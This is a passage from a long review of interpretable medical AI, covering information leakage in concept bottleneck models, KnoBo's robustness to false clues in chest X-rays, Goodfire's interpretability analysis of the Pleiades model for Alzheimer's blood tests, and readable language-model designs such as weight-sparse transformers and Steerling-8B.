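Predicting severity from the true score for one of the findings gave an error of 0.80. The jointly trained model, using only that finding, had an error of 0.44, nearly as low as with all ten. Its score, though labeled as one finding, must have contained the network's own estimate of severity.

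Independent training largely avoids this because f learns from the true findings, so it cannot learn to use anything else that g's scores contain. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. For knees, using it would sacrifice little accuracy, as the independent version's error was only 0.017 higher than the joint version's and no worse than the ordinary network's.

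Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that scores can leak extra information even when g learns the findings without any knowledge of the final task. They used images of handwritten digits with all the fours and fives removed. One network scored each image for two "findings", whether it was a four and whether it was a five. A second network used those two scores to decide whether the digit was odd or even. The true answer to both questions was always no, so the second network should have been right 50 per cent of the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

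This happens because a score reflects how much an image resembles a four, which differs between digits. A nine, for example, may look more like a four than a zero does. The second network learned to use these resemblances. Similarly, even if a model's score for tremor predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremor itself may not.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unnamed score to absorb any missing information and forcing the scores to be uncorrelated, but information still leaked. Rounding every score to yes or no is not a complete solution either, because ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, which can encode plenty of information about an image that has nothing to do with the questions.

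Leakage gets worse when the list of findings is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained model only two of the three findings on which the answer to an artificial problem depended. The model's AUC was 0.999, although the true values of those two findings supported an AUC of only 0.875. They point out that such a gap can help developers, because it suggests that the list needs better findings and that experts should help look for them.

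Later designs try to limit leakage during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a requirement that each internal score be predictable from its own finding. All knees with moderate spurs should then get about the same score, and the model is penalized for giving some of them 2.3. If the list of findings is incomplete, removing the extra information will probably reduce accuracy, but the drop would at least show how accurate the model can be using only the named findings.

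Researchers have also begun to measure leakage in medical models. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), on a form of acute lung failure, uses two measures. The first compares how much a predicted finding reveals about the diagnosis with how much the true finding does. The second is how much one finding's score reveals about another's. The paper reports less leakage in its model than in a plain bottleneck, mainly on the second measure. That measure is hard to interpret alone because many findings occur together in patients, so even perfect scores would reveal something about each other.

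### Findings supplied by foundation models

Concept bottlenecks used to require experts to label every finding in every training image, a burden that *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes as substantial. Foundation models can now do much of this work. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built a system called KnoBo that uses them at several stages:

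1. A search program finds passages about the disease in medical documents, such as articles from PubMed.
2. GPT-4 reads the passages and proposes findings as questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy area in the lung). Its proposals become new search terms, and the process repeats until there are 150 findings.
3. A smaller language model reads the written reports that accompany a separate collection of 377,110 chest X-rays and labels whether each report implies each finding.
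4. For each finding, a simple classifier learns from these labels to estimate the probability that an image shows it.
5. A weighted sum of the 150 probabilities gives the diagnosis. A language model states in advance whether each finding should count for or against each disease, and training penalises weights that disagree.

Doctors can trace every finding to the passage that suggested it. Two medical students rated a sample of the X-ray findings from PubMed at 3.70 out of 4 for relevance but only 2.77 for whether a person could verify them from the image. A language model working from text can easily propose a finding that matters medically but is hard to see.

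The labels can also be unreliable. Yang and colleagues had no written reports for skin images, so they asked GPT-4V, a model that accepts pictures, to write captions. Such models sometimes make little use of the picture. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a model that answers questions about microscope slides of tissue. It was right 74.82 per cent of the time with the slide and 74.41 per cent without it. That was a different model and task, but the result is a good reason to check machine-written labels against an expert's.

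Another method saves effort by skipping the labels and using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to score how well an image fits the name of a finding. Liu, Lin and Tang (2026), in *Local–Global Aware Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Image Classification*, warn that these scores are unreliable when the evidence is in one small area, as it often is in medical images. When Yang and colleagues replaced KnoBo's classifiers with such scores, KnoBo performed markedly worse.

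### A network that recognised the hospital

KnoBo's developers mainly wanted a model that would keep working when the hospital or the patients changed. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had shown that an ordinary network can do much worse on patients from elsewhere. They trained one to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

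Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. Over 90 per cent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network did much worse within each institution (AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733) than on the two combined, which suggests that it was using the source of the image.

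Another network could identify the source of nearly every image from these two institutions. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also indicated the source.

Zech and colleagues then varied the pneumonia rates deliberately. When the rate was 5 per cent at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network's AUC was 0.739 in the usual test, on patients from those two institutions, and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 in the usual test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

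A concept bottleneck would stop the metal marker from affecting the diagnosis directly, because the final step would receive only findings, but the marker could still affect those findings. Consolidation, a filling of the air spaces that is typical of pneumonia, was recorded in 59.7 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 4.2 per cent of the NIH images, partly because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports was more liberal. A network trained on both sets could learn to predict consolidation from the marker, and the final step, though working correctly, would then infer pneumonia from a false finding.

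As with AsymMirai's red box, a radiologist could at least spot the mistake, in this case a high score for consolidation on an X-ray of clear lungs.

### KnoBo when the hospital or patients change

Yang and colleagues tested for this kind of failure by building datasets that deliberately contained a false clue. For example, nearly all the training images of one lung condition might come from men and nearly all those of another from women, with the pattern reversed in the test images. They compared KnoBo with a large image transformer. In the table, "same" means that the test images kept the training pattern, and "reversed" means that they had the opposite one. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

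| False clue | Transformer, same | Transformer, reversed | KnoBo, same | KnoBo, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 97.0% | 30.9% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| X-ray: age | 97.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% | 38.8% |
| X-ray: standing or lying down | 99.7% | 2.7% | 95.7% | 45.3% |
| X-ray: race | 89.4% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| X-ray: source of the image | 99.9% | 0.1% | 91.6% | 52.3% |
| **X-ray average** | **96.7%** | **17.0%** | **89.7%** | **58.8%** |
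| **Skin lesion average** | **95.6%** | **47.6%** | **86.0%** | **70.5%** |

KnoBo was far more robust, but it still did about as badly as guessing, or worse, on three of the five X-ray tests. Its final step has no access to the image, so the misleading information must have come through the finding scores. Mahinpei and colleagues' results with digits suggest how this could happen. A probability for "lung collapse" can vary slightly with the scanner or the patient's position, and the final step can learn to use that variation. Real differences in how sick the patients were could have the same effect. The main experiments don't measure leakage, so they can't distinguish between these two causes.

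The readable structure also explains only part of KnoBo's gain. Yang and colleagues trained a black box on the same labels for the findings, and it scored 55.1 per cent on the reversed X-ray tests, close to KnoBo's 58.8. Most of the gain on X-rays seems to come from teaching a network about medical findings, whether or not people can read the result. The structure mattered more on skin lesions, where the black box scored 59.1 per cent and KnoBo 70.5.

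The benefit can disappear if the diagnosis also draws on image information that bypasses the findings. Yang and colleagues also tested a hybrid that used KnoBo's findings but added a black-box correction to the diagnosis. It scored 30.6 per cent on the reversed X-ray tests, almost the same as a simple black box built on the same image features (30.7). A doctor could have read all 150 findings in the hybrid without learning that it was relying on a false clue.

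These tests are much harsher than most real moves between hospitals, where a pattern weakens but doesn't completely reverse. On ten ordinary datasets with no planted clue, KnoBo averaged 73.1 per cent on X-rays, compared with 73.8 for the best black box. On skin lesions it scored 78.1 per cent and the transformer 84.3, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the lack of large image collections with written reports. Without them, a model had to generate the labels, whereas good ones were available for X-rays.

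### When no single finding matters

A more recent bottleneck for polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn cancerous, illustrates why accuracy is not enough. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* reports an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 93.79 per cent. When the researchers set each finding to zero in turn, the largest change came from removing "necrotic or darkened tissue areas", which lowered the F1 score by only 0.80 percentage points.

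The researchers see this as a sign that the model weighs many features together, as specialists do. Leakage would produce the same result, because if every score carries some general information about the image, the others can make up for the loss of any one. The ARDS paper warns that information shared between findings can keep the diagnosis accurate even when the individual findings are poor. The polyp researchers also caution that setting a finding to zero creates inputs unlike those in training.

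Either way, a doctor who corrected one finding would usually see little change in the diagnosis, which removes much of the practical advantage Koh and colleagues claimed for the design. Repeating Margeloiu and colleagues' experiment would help show which explanation is right. If a polyp model trained with a single finding still scored far higher than the true value of that finding allows, its findings would be encoding something other than what they are named for.

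## Turning a large Alzheimer's model into a small readable test

A concept bottleneck needs a list of findings before training starts. For early Alzheimer's disease, nobody knows which features of a blood sample should be on the list, which is a reason to use a large model to look for them. The company Prima Mente built such a model, Pleiades, and another company, Goodfire, examined it to learn which features it used.

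### Pleiades and the benefits of scale

Pleiades is a family of foundation models for human DNA and its methylation. Methylation adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to DNA and helps control which genes are active. A neuron and a white blood cell have essentially the same DNA sequence but different methylation, so the tags carry information about a cell's type and condition.

*Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* describes three versions of a model, with 90 million, 600 million and 7 billion parameters. Prima Mente trained them on 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for one letter of DNA or a methyl group. The developers report that larger versions did better on every task they tried, such as finding the stretches of DNA that regulate genes.

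This is strong evidence that scale is valuable in biomedicine. The argument for futility that Malinverno and colleagues set out relied on language and image models, but Pleiades shows similar gains from size on biological data. Its three versions belong to one series and share the same training data, so size is the most likely reason for the differences between them.

Comparisons with other developers' models are harder to interpret. According to *BioByte 127*, from the newsletter Decoding Bio, the largest Pleiades model came first on 15 of 18 benchmark tasks. On tasks that depend on methylation, even the smaller versions beat the best rival, but that rival had not been trained on methylation data, so training data may have mattered as much as size.

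### Detecting Alzheimer's from blood

Dying cells release fragments of their DNA into the blood, and a small share of this cell-free DNA comes from the brain. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) used cell-free DNA to detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes the data and the method. The training group consisted of 81 people from an Oxford University study, about half of them with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. The patients and controls were similar in age and sex, and their samples yielded over 30 billion fragments in total. The prediction has four steps:

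1. Software keeps only the fragments from selected regions of the genome, where methylation differs between the types of cell relevant to Alzheimer's.
2. Pleiades converts each fragment into an embedding.
3. A second network combines the embeddings from each region into one, and then combines the regions into a single embedding for the patient.
4. A final layer classifies the patient as having Alzheimer's or not.

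Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* cites an AUC of 0.82 from the original preprint. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports an 89 per cent "success rate" for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97 per cent when the developers added protein markers such as pTau-217. GEN does not define the rate, so nobody can compare it with an AUC.

The prediction is a black box. Decoding Bio notes that the developers themselves found it hard to tell which biological mechanisms were at work.

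### How Goodfire found the fragment lengths

Goodfire started with probes, which are simple models that predict a known property from a network's internal numbers. Its probes accurately predicted a fragment's length and methylation from the Pleiades embedding, but were less accurate at predicting where in the genome the fragment came from. But a probe shows only that the embedding contains the information, and the disease classifier might not use it.

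To find out what the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings, the same kind of tool that Ghosh and colleagues used on Mammo-FM. It rewrites each embedding, x, as a combination of a few features:

z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The first line scores every feature and sets all but the highest scores to zero. The second rebuilds the original list from the features that remain. Training adjusts the weights (W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂) to make the rebuilt list, x̂, as close as possible to x. Goodfire used a variant that limits the total number of active features across a batch of fragments, so some fragments can have more than others.

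Suppose Pleiades represents a fragment as (3, 0.2, 3), and one of the features is the pattern (1, 0, 1). The autoencoder can rewrite the fragment as 3 times that feature, or (3, 0, 3), with only a small error. Researchers then look at many fragments that score high on the feature. If nearly all of them are short, they might name it "short fragment". The name is their interpretation, and the feature may also respond to something else.

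Goodfire then used gradients, which measure how much the classifier's output would change if a feature changed slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

Fragment length may matter for a biological reason. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. About 147 letters of DNA wrap around the core of each spool, and the linking DNA brings the total to about 167. When a cell dies, enzymes tend to cut the DNA between spools, so fragment lengths reflect how the cell had packed its DNA and how it died.

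Goodfire looked for signs of this in Pleiades by plotting the embeddings in three dimensions. The fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length, and Goodfire reports that the curve's shape changes at biologically important lengths. However, it describes the curvature at 167 letters as a minimum in one place and a peak in another, so this is weak support for the finding.

### A classifier with eleven measurements

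Goodfire used the finding to build a logistic regression from fragment lengths alone. For each of 354 regions of the genome, it calculated seven measures, such as the median length and the share of fragments too short to go around a nucleosome core, which gave 2,478 candidates. It then drew 100 random samples from the training group and kept the 11 candidates that its selection method picked in at least 90 of them.

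Goodfire also replaced the measurements with ranks to reduce the effects of differences between laboratories. Suppose the median fragment lengths in three regions are 150, 160 and 170 letters. If one laboratory's procedure makes every fragment appear 10 letters longer, the medians become 160, 170 and 180, but the ranks are still 1, 2 and 3.

The test has only eleven inputs, so anyone can follow the calculation, and a geneticist could judge whether the chosen regions make sense. But most doctors would learn little from the rank of a region's fragment lengths.

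Goodfire's classifier is a distillation only in a loose sense. The readable mammography model built on Mammo-FM learned to match Mirai's risk estimates, but Goodfire's classifier seems to have learned from the patients' diagnoses. It took only the idea of measuring fragment length and some of the cut-offs from Pleiades. It could therefore classify many patients differently from Pleiades and still have a similar AUC.

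#### Results in a second group

With 2,478 candidate measures and only 81 people, some measures will separate patients from controls by chance. Even if none were related to Alzheimer's, about 124 would pass a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate. Resampling the same 81 people doesn't solve this, because a chance difference in the group will appear in most of the samples.

The more informative test used 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, which differed in age and method of diagnosis. Goodfire also built classifiers from the two kinds of measurement that earlier studies had used, methylation and the share of DNA from each cell type.

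| Measurements used | AUC in OPTIMA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three on its own, and adding either of the others seemed to help, but the intervals are very wide. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, one badly wrong estimate could lower the AUC by 0.08.

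The low figures for methylation come from Goodfire's own classifiers, not from other groups' published tests, such as the one in *Artificial Intelligence and Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiling* (Bahado-Singh, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2022). Other evidence on methylation is mixed. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found 102 sites where methylation in cell-free DNA was associated with the disease. *Plasma cell-free DNA methylation marks for episodic memory impairment*, a pilot study of Finnish twins, found no significant markers, and the amount of DNA and its coverage of the genome varied greatly from person to person. Methylation may be a real signal that is hard to measure consistently. If so, a larger study might find a smaller advantage for fragment length.

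#### How much accuracy the small classifier lost

Goodfire's text gives no AUC for Pleiades in OPTIMA, so we can't tell how much accuracy is lost by using the small classifier instead. The preprint reports 0.82 for Pleiades, compared with 0.78 for fragment length and 0.84 for the combined classifier, but these comparisons are unreliable because the preprint's figure may describe different patients. If Pleiades had scored 0.90 in OPTIMA, the small classifier would be much less accurate, but if its score had fallen to 0.70, as often happens when models are tested in a new cohort, the small classifier would be the better test.

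The small classifier may therefore match Pleiades, but this result is not good evidence that it does. Prima Mente could settle the question by running both models on the same new patients, preferably several hundred.

### Who has checked the finding

Goodfire published the analysis on its own website with its customer, Prima Mente. *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* presents the project as a customer story and says that a publication is still to come. The account by Niki and colleagues is a preprint. The programmes of two machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, list *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, but its abstract does not mention Alzheimer's, so any review it received is little reassurance about the disease results.

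No independent group appears to have repeated Goodfire's Alzheimer's finding. The nearest work is by Medina, Vulpescu and colleagues (2026), who studied fragment patterns in 1,576 people, some of them with neurodegenerative conditions. They used liver disease as their main example of a disease-specific test. Researchers have studied fragments most in cancer, and this work makes it more plausible that fragments also carry information about other diseases.

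#### Blood handling and age

Fragment length could also predict Alzheimer's for reasons unrelated to the disease. White blood cells that die in the tube after collection release their DNA, so the mix of fragments can depend on how long the blood stood before processing. If a clinic took the patients' samples and a research centre took the controls', a classifier could learn to tell the groups apart by the difference in delay. Nebius' *Scaling Pleiades*, an article by Prima Mente's cloud provider, acknowledges that samples from the same tissue can behave differently depending on handling.

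Ranking the regions removes an effect that is the same in every region, but DNA from white blood cells might change some regions more than others. Decoding Bio also mentions a check in which Pleiades could distinguish human DNA from quality-control DNA by its clinical signal. Such a check can help expose sequencing problems, but it would miss a delay that affected the blood before the control DNA was added.

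Age is another possible cause. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* examined 1,446 people and found that fragment sizes changed with age. Age is unlikely to explain what the classifier learned in Oxford, where patients and controls were similar in age. It could still affect the result in OPTIMA if patients there were older than controls.

When Goodfire tried the final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset, the AUC was 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. The result is also modest evidence that the classifier wasn't detecting a general difference in how clinics handle patients' and volunteers' blood, since that should have affected Parkinson's patients too. But a classifier that worked only under the conditions of the Alzheimer's cohorts would have failed on this dataset too.

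Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability can show which features drive a prediction, but not whether those features reflect the biology of the disease or how the data was collected.

### Rivals or stages of one project

Large models can help researchers build transparent ones, rather than only compete with them. In this project, the large model came first, and studying it suggested what the transparent one should measure. Donnelly and colleagues' mirroring test of Mirai had similarly led them to a simpler model. If this sequence works often, better foundation models would make readable models easier to build, so their success would be a poor reason to give up on readable models.

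But it is unclear how much Pleiades contributed. Cancer researchers were already using fragment length, so someone could have calculated the same 2,478 measures for Alzheimer's patients without a foundation model. Goodfire responds that there were too many possible signals to test them all, and that Pleiades indicated which to try first. This saves time when each candidate needs laboratory work, but it matters less for a logistic regression, which takes almost no time to run.

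Decoding Bio reports that larger versions of Pleiades predicted disease better, which is puzzling because measuring the length of a fragment doesn't require 7 billion parameters. The larger models may have used signals that Goodfire's nine features miss, or the improvement may have been partly chance in such a small group.

A hospital choosing a test would still have to pick between the two models. GEN reports that a study at 15 UK sites is using Pleiades, and according to Nebius, Prima Mente plans to expand the model beyond 100 billion parameters. The company evidently doesn't regard the small classifier as a replacement for it.

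### Whether a post hoc analysis can produce knowledge

Goodfire analyzed Pleiades post hoc, and Rudin objects that post hoc explanations must misdescribe the model somewhere. Oh (2024) replies in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that this need not matter in science. A scientist usually wants to understand the disease rather than the model, and an approximate account of the model can suggest a hypothesis about the disease that researchers then test. Oh calls this "mediated understanding" and requires "bounded factivity", meaning that researchers must state where their simplifications hold and check the claims against evidence.

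Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue in type 2 diabetes. Their most accurate model relied on nerve tissue and two less-studied types of hormone-producing cell, rather than the insulin-producing cells that most researchers focus on. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells and found it was shorter in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

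Oh also argues that a readable model is itself a simplification of the world, so people who accept one should be willing to accept a simplified explanation of a black box. The comparison is not quite fair, because both can be wrong about the patients, but a post hoc explanation can also be wrong about the model. Oh himself cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular explanation methods, including SHAP, can do no better than guessing at how a network behaves, though methods designed for a particular task can do better.

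For discovery, however, Oh's defence seems right. If Goodfire had misread its nine features and Pleiades was responding to something else, the logistic regression would still have an AUC of 0.78 in OPTIMA, because that figure depends only on the patients' fragments and diagnoses, so a mistaken explanation can lead to a true hypothesis. The mistake would matter much more if a doctor were using the explanation to decide whether to trust Pleiades about a particular patient.

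The harder objection is that a correct prediction and a plausible mechanism still do not establish a cause. Oh draws on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that a model can show how something might happen, but that we need evidence linking the model to the world before we can say how it does happen. The diabetes study and Goodfire each found only an association. Goodfire adds that some of the chosen regions lie near genes with a known or plausible connection to Alzheimer's, but this is weak support because many genes have some plausible connection to the disease.

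The experiments needed depend on how the finding will be used. For a blood test, researchers could split each person's sample, process one half immediately and the other after a delay, and see whether the eleven measures change. They could then try the classifier, without further changes, on a large new cohort. Researchers could develop a reliable test without knowing why the fragments differ, but for a drug they would have to show that Alzheimer's changes how particular cells cut or release their DNA, and that this change affects the disease. Goodfire says that experimental validation of the biomarkers is under way.

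## Language models built to be interpretable and language models that explain themselves

Goodfire could turn part of what Pleiades had learned into eleven measurements because the task had a yes-or-no answer. Many clinical questions don't. A doctor might ask what could explain three weeks of headaches in a man of 60 who takes blood thinners and recently fell, and which scan he should have first. Nobody can list in advance every finding and answer such questions might involve, so nobody can build a decision tree or an additive model for them. Language is therefore the strongest case for the claim that transparent models cannot match black boxes.

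*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gives an idea of how well commercial language models answer medical questions. The researchers tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer, apparently on about 100 questions, judging by the width of the confidence intervals. Claude followed the wrong hint 80 per cent of the time, so at most 20 per cent of its answers could have been right with the hint. Its accuracy was 69 points higher without the hint, so it must have been between 69 and 89 per cent. The same arithmetic gives 65 to 91 per cent for ChatGPT and 74 to 89 per cent for Gemini.

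Questions with one known answer are easier than the doctor's question about headaches, and the models were too easy to mislead. Still, none of the readable models in the earlier cases could have attempted the test. Researchers have tried to combine this ability with readability by building language models with readable parts.

### A layer of named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) converted existing language models into concept bottlenecks like the one for knee X-rays. They began with models that sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable restaurant reviews. ChatGPT proposed concepts for each category, such as "overpriced" for unfavourable reviews. A second program scored how closely each text matched each concept, and the language model learned to reproduce these scores. A weighted sum of the scores then gave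 the category.

The main version used RoBERTa, a small model with about 125 million parameters. Its accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary RoBERTa's on all four datasets and slightly higher on two, but without a correction to the concept scores used in training, it was one to five points behind. For each training text, the correction set to zero the score of any concept that belonged to the wrong category, so a favourable review that complained about the price would get a zero for "overpriced". Sun and colleagues describe this as fixing mistaken labels, but it also puts the right answer into the concept scores, which is a form of leakage.

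One of their experiments suggests that the scores don't measure exactly what they are named for. When they deleted "overpriced" from the model, 2,726 reviews changed from unfavourable to favourable. Another language model classified 79 per cent of these reviews as complaining about overpricing. The other 564 apparently did not, so the score probably also responded to something besides price.

Writing text is harder because a few named concepts cannot determine every word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second layer of unnamed signals beside the named ones in Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters. They trained the unnamed layer to contain as little information as possible about the named concepts, so that the model could not bypass the named layer. In a version trained on news, the named concepts were world news, sport, business and technology. Raising the signal for one of these concepts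 produced a text on that topic 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when the unnamed layer was not trained this way.

The loss in quality was larger for generated text. Sun and colleagues used a standard Llama 3 to score the texts by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely words. The concept version's texts had higher perplexity than the ordinary version's on three of four datasets, and about twice as high on restaurant reviews (13.0 against 6.6). Sun and colleagues consider the two versions' scores similar because broken sentences score around 500.

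A reader of the news version can see how much each of the four topics raised or lowered the chance of a given word. Nearly everything else in a sentence, including its facts and logic, passes through the unnamed layer. *Concept Layers* (2025) also objects that these models are specific to one task and depend on another language model to supply the concepts.

#### Proteins

Concept labels are more reliable for proteins because software can calculate some properties directly from the sequence of amino acids. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models to fill in missing amino acids using 718 concepts, including molecular weight and how strongly a protein repels water. The table shows perplexity on 10,000 antibodies (lower is better).

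| Model | 24 million parameters | 150 million | 650 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| ESM2 (ordinary) | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| LBSTER (ordinary) | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| Given the concepts as input | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |

The concept models beat ESM2 at every size where the table allows a comparison, but differences in training could explain that. The models in the last row, which learned from the same data as the concept models, did better than the concept models at 150 million parameters, but they were also given some of the true concept values. The largest concept model was no better than the one with 650 million parameters, while ESM2 was still improving with size. One test set isn't enough to tell whether the concepts limited the largest model's performance.

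The last step of the calculation is a weighted sum, so a biochemist can read how much each concept contributes to each choice of amino acid. She could check that asking for a more water-repellent protein favours water-repellent amino acids. Ismail and colleagues report that such requests change the requested property about three times as much as they do in comparison models. But as in the news-writing model, an unnamed component also feeds into the sum. Training encourages this component to carry different information from the concepts but does not guarantee it.

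### Networks with most of their connections removed

Concept layers leave most of the network unreadable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the rest readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

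They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could perform it with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. This is a complete account of how the model does this task, and no one can explain a diagnosis from ChatGPT nearly as fully.

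Reading another circuit revealed that the model could close too few brackets in a long list. Python programmers write lists in square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model estimated how many brackets were open by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and an average above 0.15 means "two brackets". After 10 symbols, a simple list averages 1/10 = 0.1 and a list inside a list averages 2/10 = 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 40 symbols, the average for the list inside a list has fallen to 2/40 = 0.05, so the model closes only one bracket.

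The researchers predicted this error from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This error, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, shows that reading a model can reveal faults people had no particular reason to look for.

Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the tasks were trivial compared with a diagnosis. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. That may make interpretation easier to automate.

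The main obstacle is that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say training frontier models this way will be infeasible. Instead, they hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3 and look for the same circuits in larger ones. They have also trained sparse models to mirror ordinary ones, and in two small examples, changing a readable part of the sparse model had the expected effect on its ordinary counterpart.

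### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is the most ambitious attempt to build named concepts into a general-purpose language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*) trained its 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It generates text by filling in blanks, one block of 64 tokens at a time.

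The model needed concept labels for far more text than people could read, so Guide Labs built a program that extracted topics from millions of documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens. In a small study, people rated how well the names of concepts fitted their most characteristic words. Names written by the program averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. These ratings are encouraging, but the study did not test whether the finished model uses each concept as its name implies.

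Just before Steerling chooses a word, a concept layer rebuilds the network's internal signal, h, as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from the named concepts. The second, u, comes from about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is what the concepts do not capture. The next step is linear, so the score for each possible word is also an exact sum of the three contributions. In the final design, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to a word.

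Suppose that Steerling is answering a question about a cough and that these contributions (invented here) make up its score for the word "pneumonia":

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Named concept: lung infections | +1.8 |
| Named concept: cautious tone | −0.3 |
| Unnamed concepts | +5.5 |
| Remainder | +1.0 |
| **Total score** | **8.0** |

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of the model's output that passes through concepts by adding the sizes of k's and u's contributions and dividing by the sum of the sizes of all three. In this example, the share is (1.5 + 5.5) / 8.0, or 87.5 per cent, close to the 87.6 per cent they report for the real model. But named concepts account for only 1.5 / 8.0, or 19 per cent. The published share counts unnamed concepts as interpretable, so it could be high even if people could interpret very little. Researchers could try to name the other concepts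 by looking at the texts that activate them, as Goodfire did with Pleiades, but that would be post hoc interpretation, with the usual risk of error.

The named concepts may also contain more information than their names suggest. To limit this leakage, Madsen and colleagues supplied true labels for part of the early training, then phased them out so the model would learn to work without them. Leakage could have occurred at that stage.

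Even if every topic were named perfectly, a doctor would learn which topics influenced a word but not why the model preferred one diagnosis to another. "Lung infections" might contribute to "pneumonia" and to "bronchitis" in much the same way. The model compares the two in the layers underneath, which nobody can read. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, therefore calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model".

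Steerling offers two other kinds of explanation. The first estimates which words in the question influenced the answer by comparing each with a blank. The model was trained on texts full of blanks, so this comparison is more natural than those most post hoc methods can make. The second finds passages in the training data that resemble the answer. A doctor could use these to look for a source, but a resemblance does not show that the model learned its answer from that passage.

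#### What the concepts cost

The table compares Steerling with other models of similar size before any of them had been tuned to follow instructions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, including medicine. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Model | Training compute (Steerling = 1) | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 45.9% | 48.2% |
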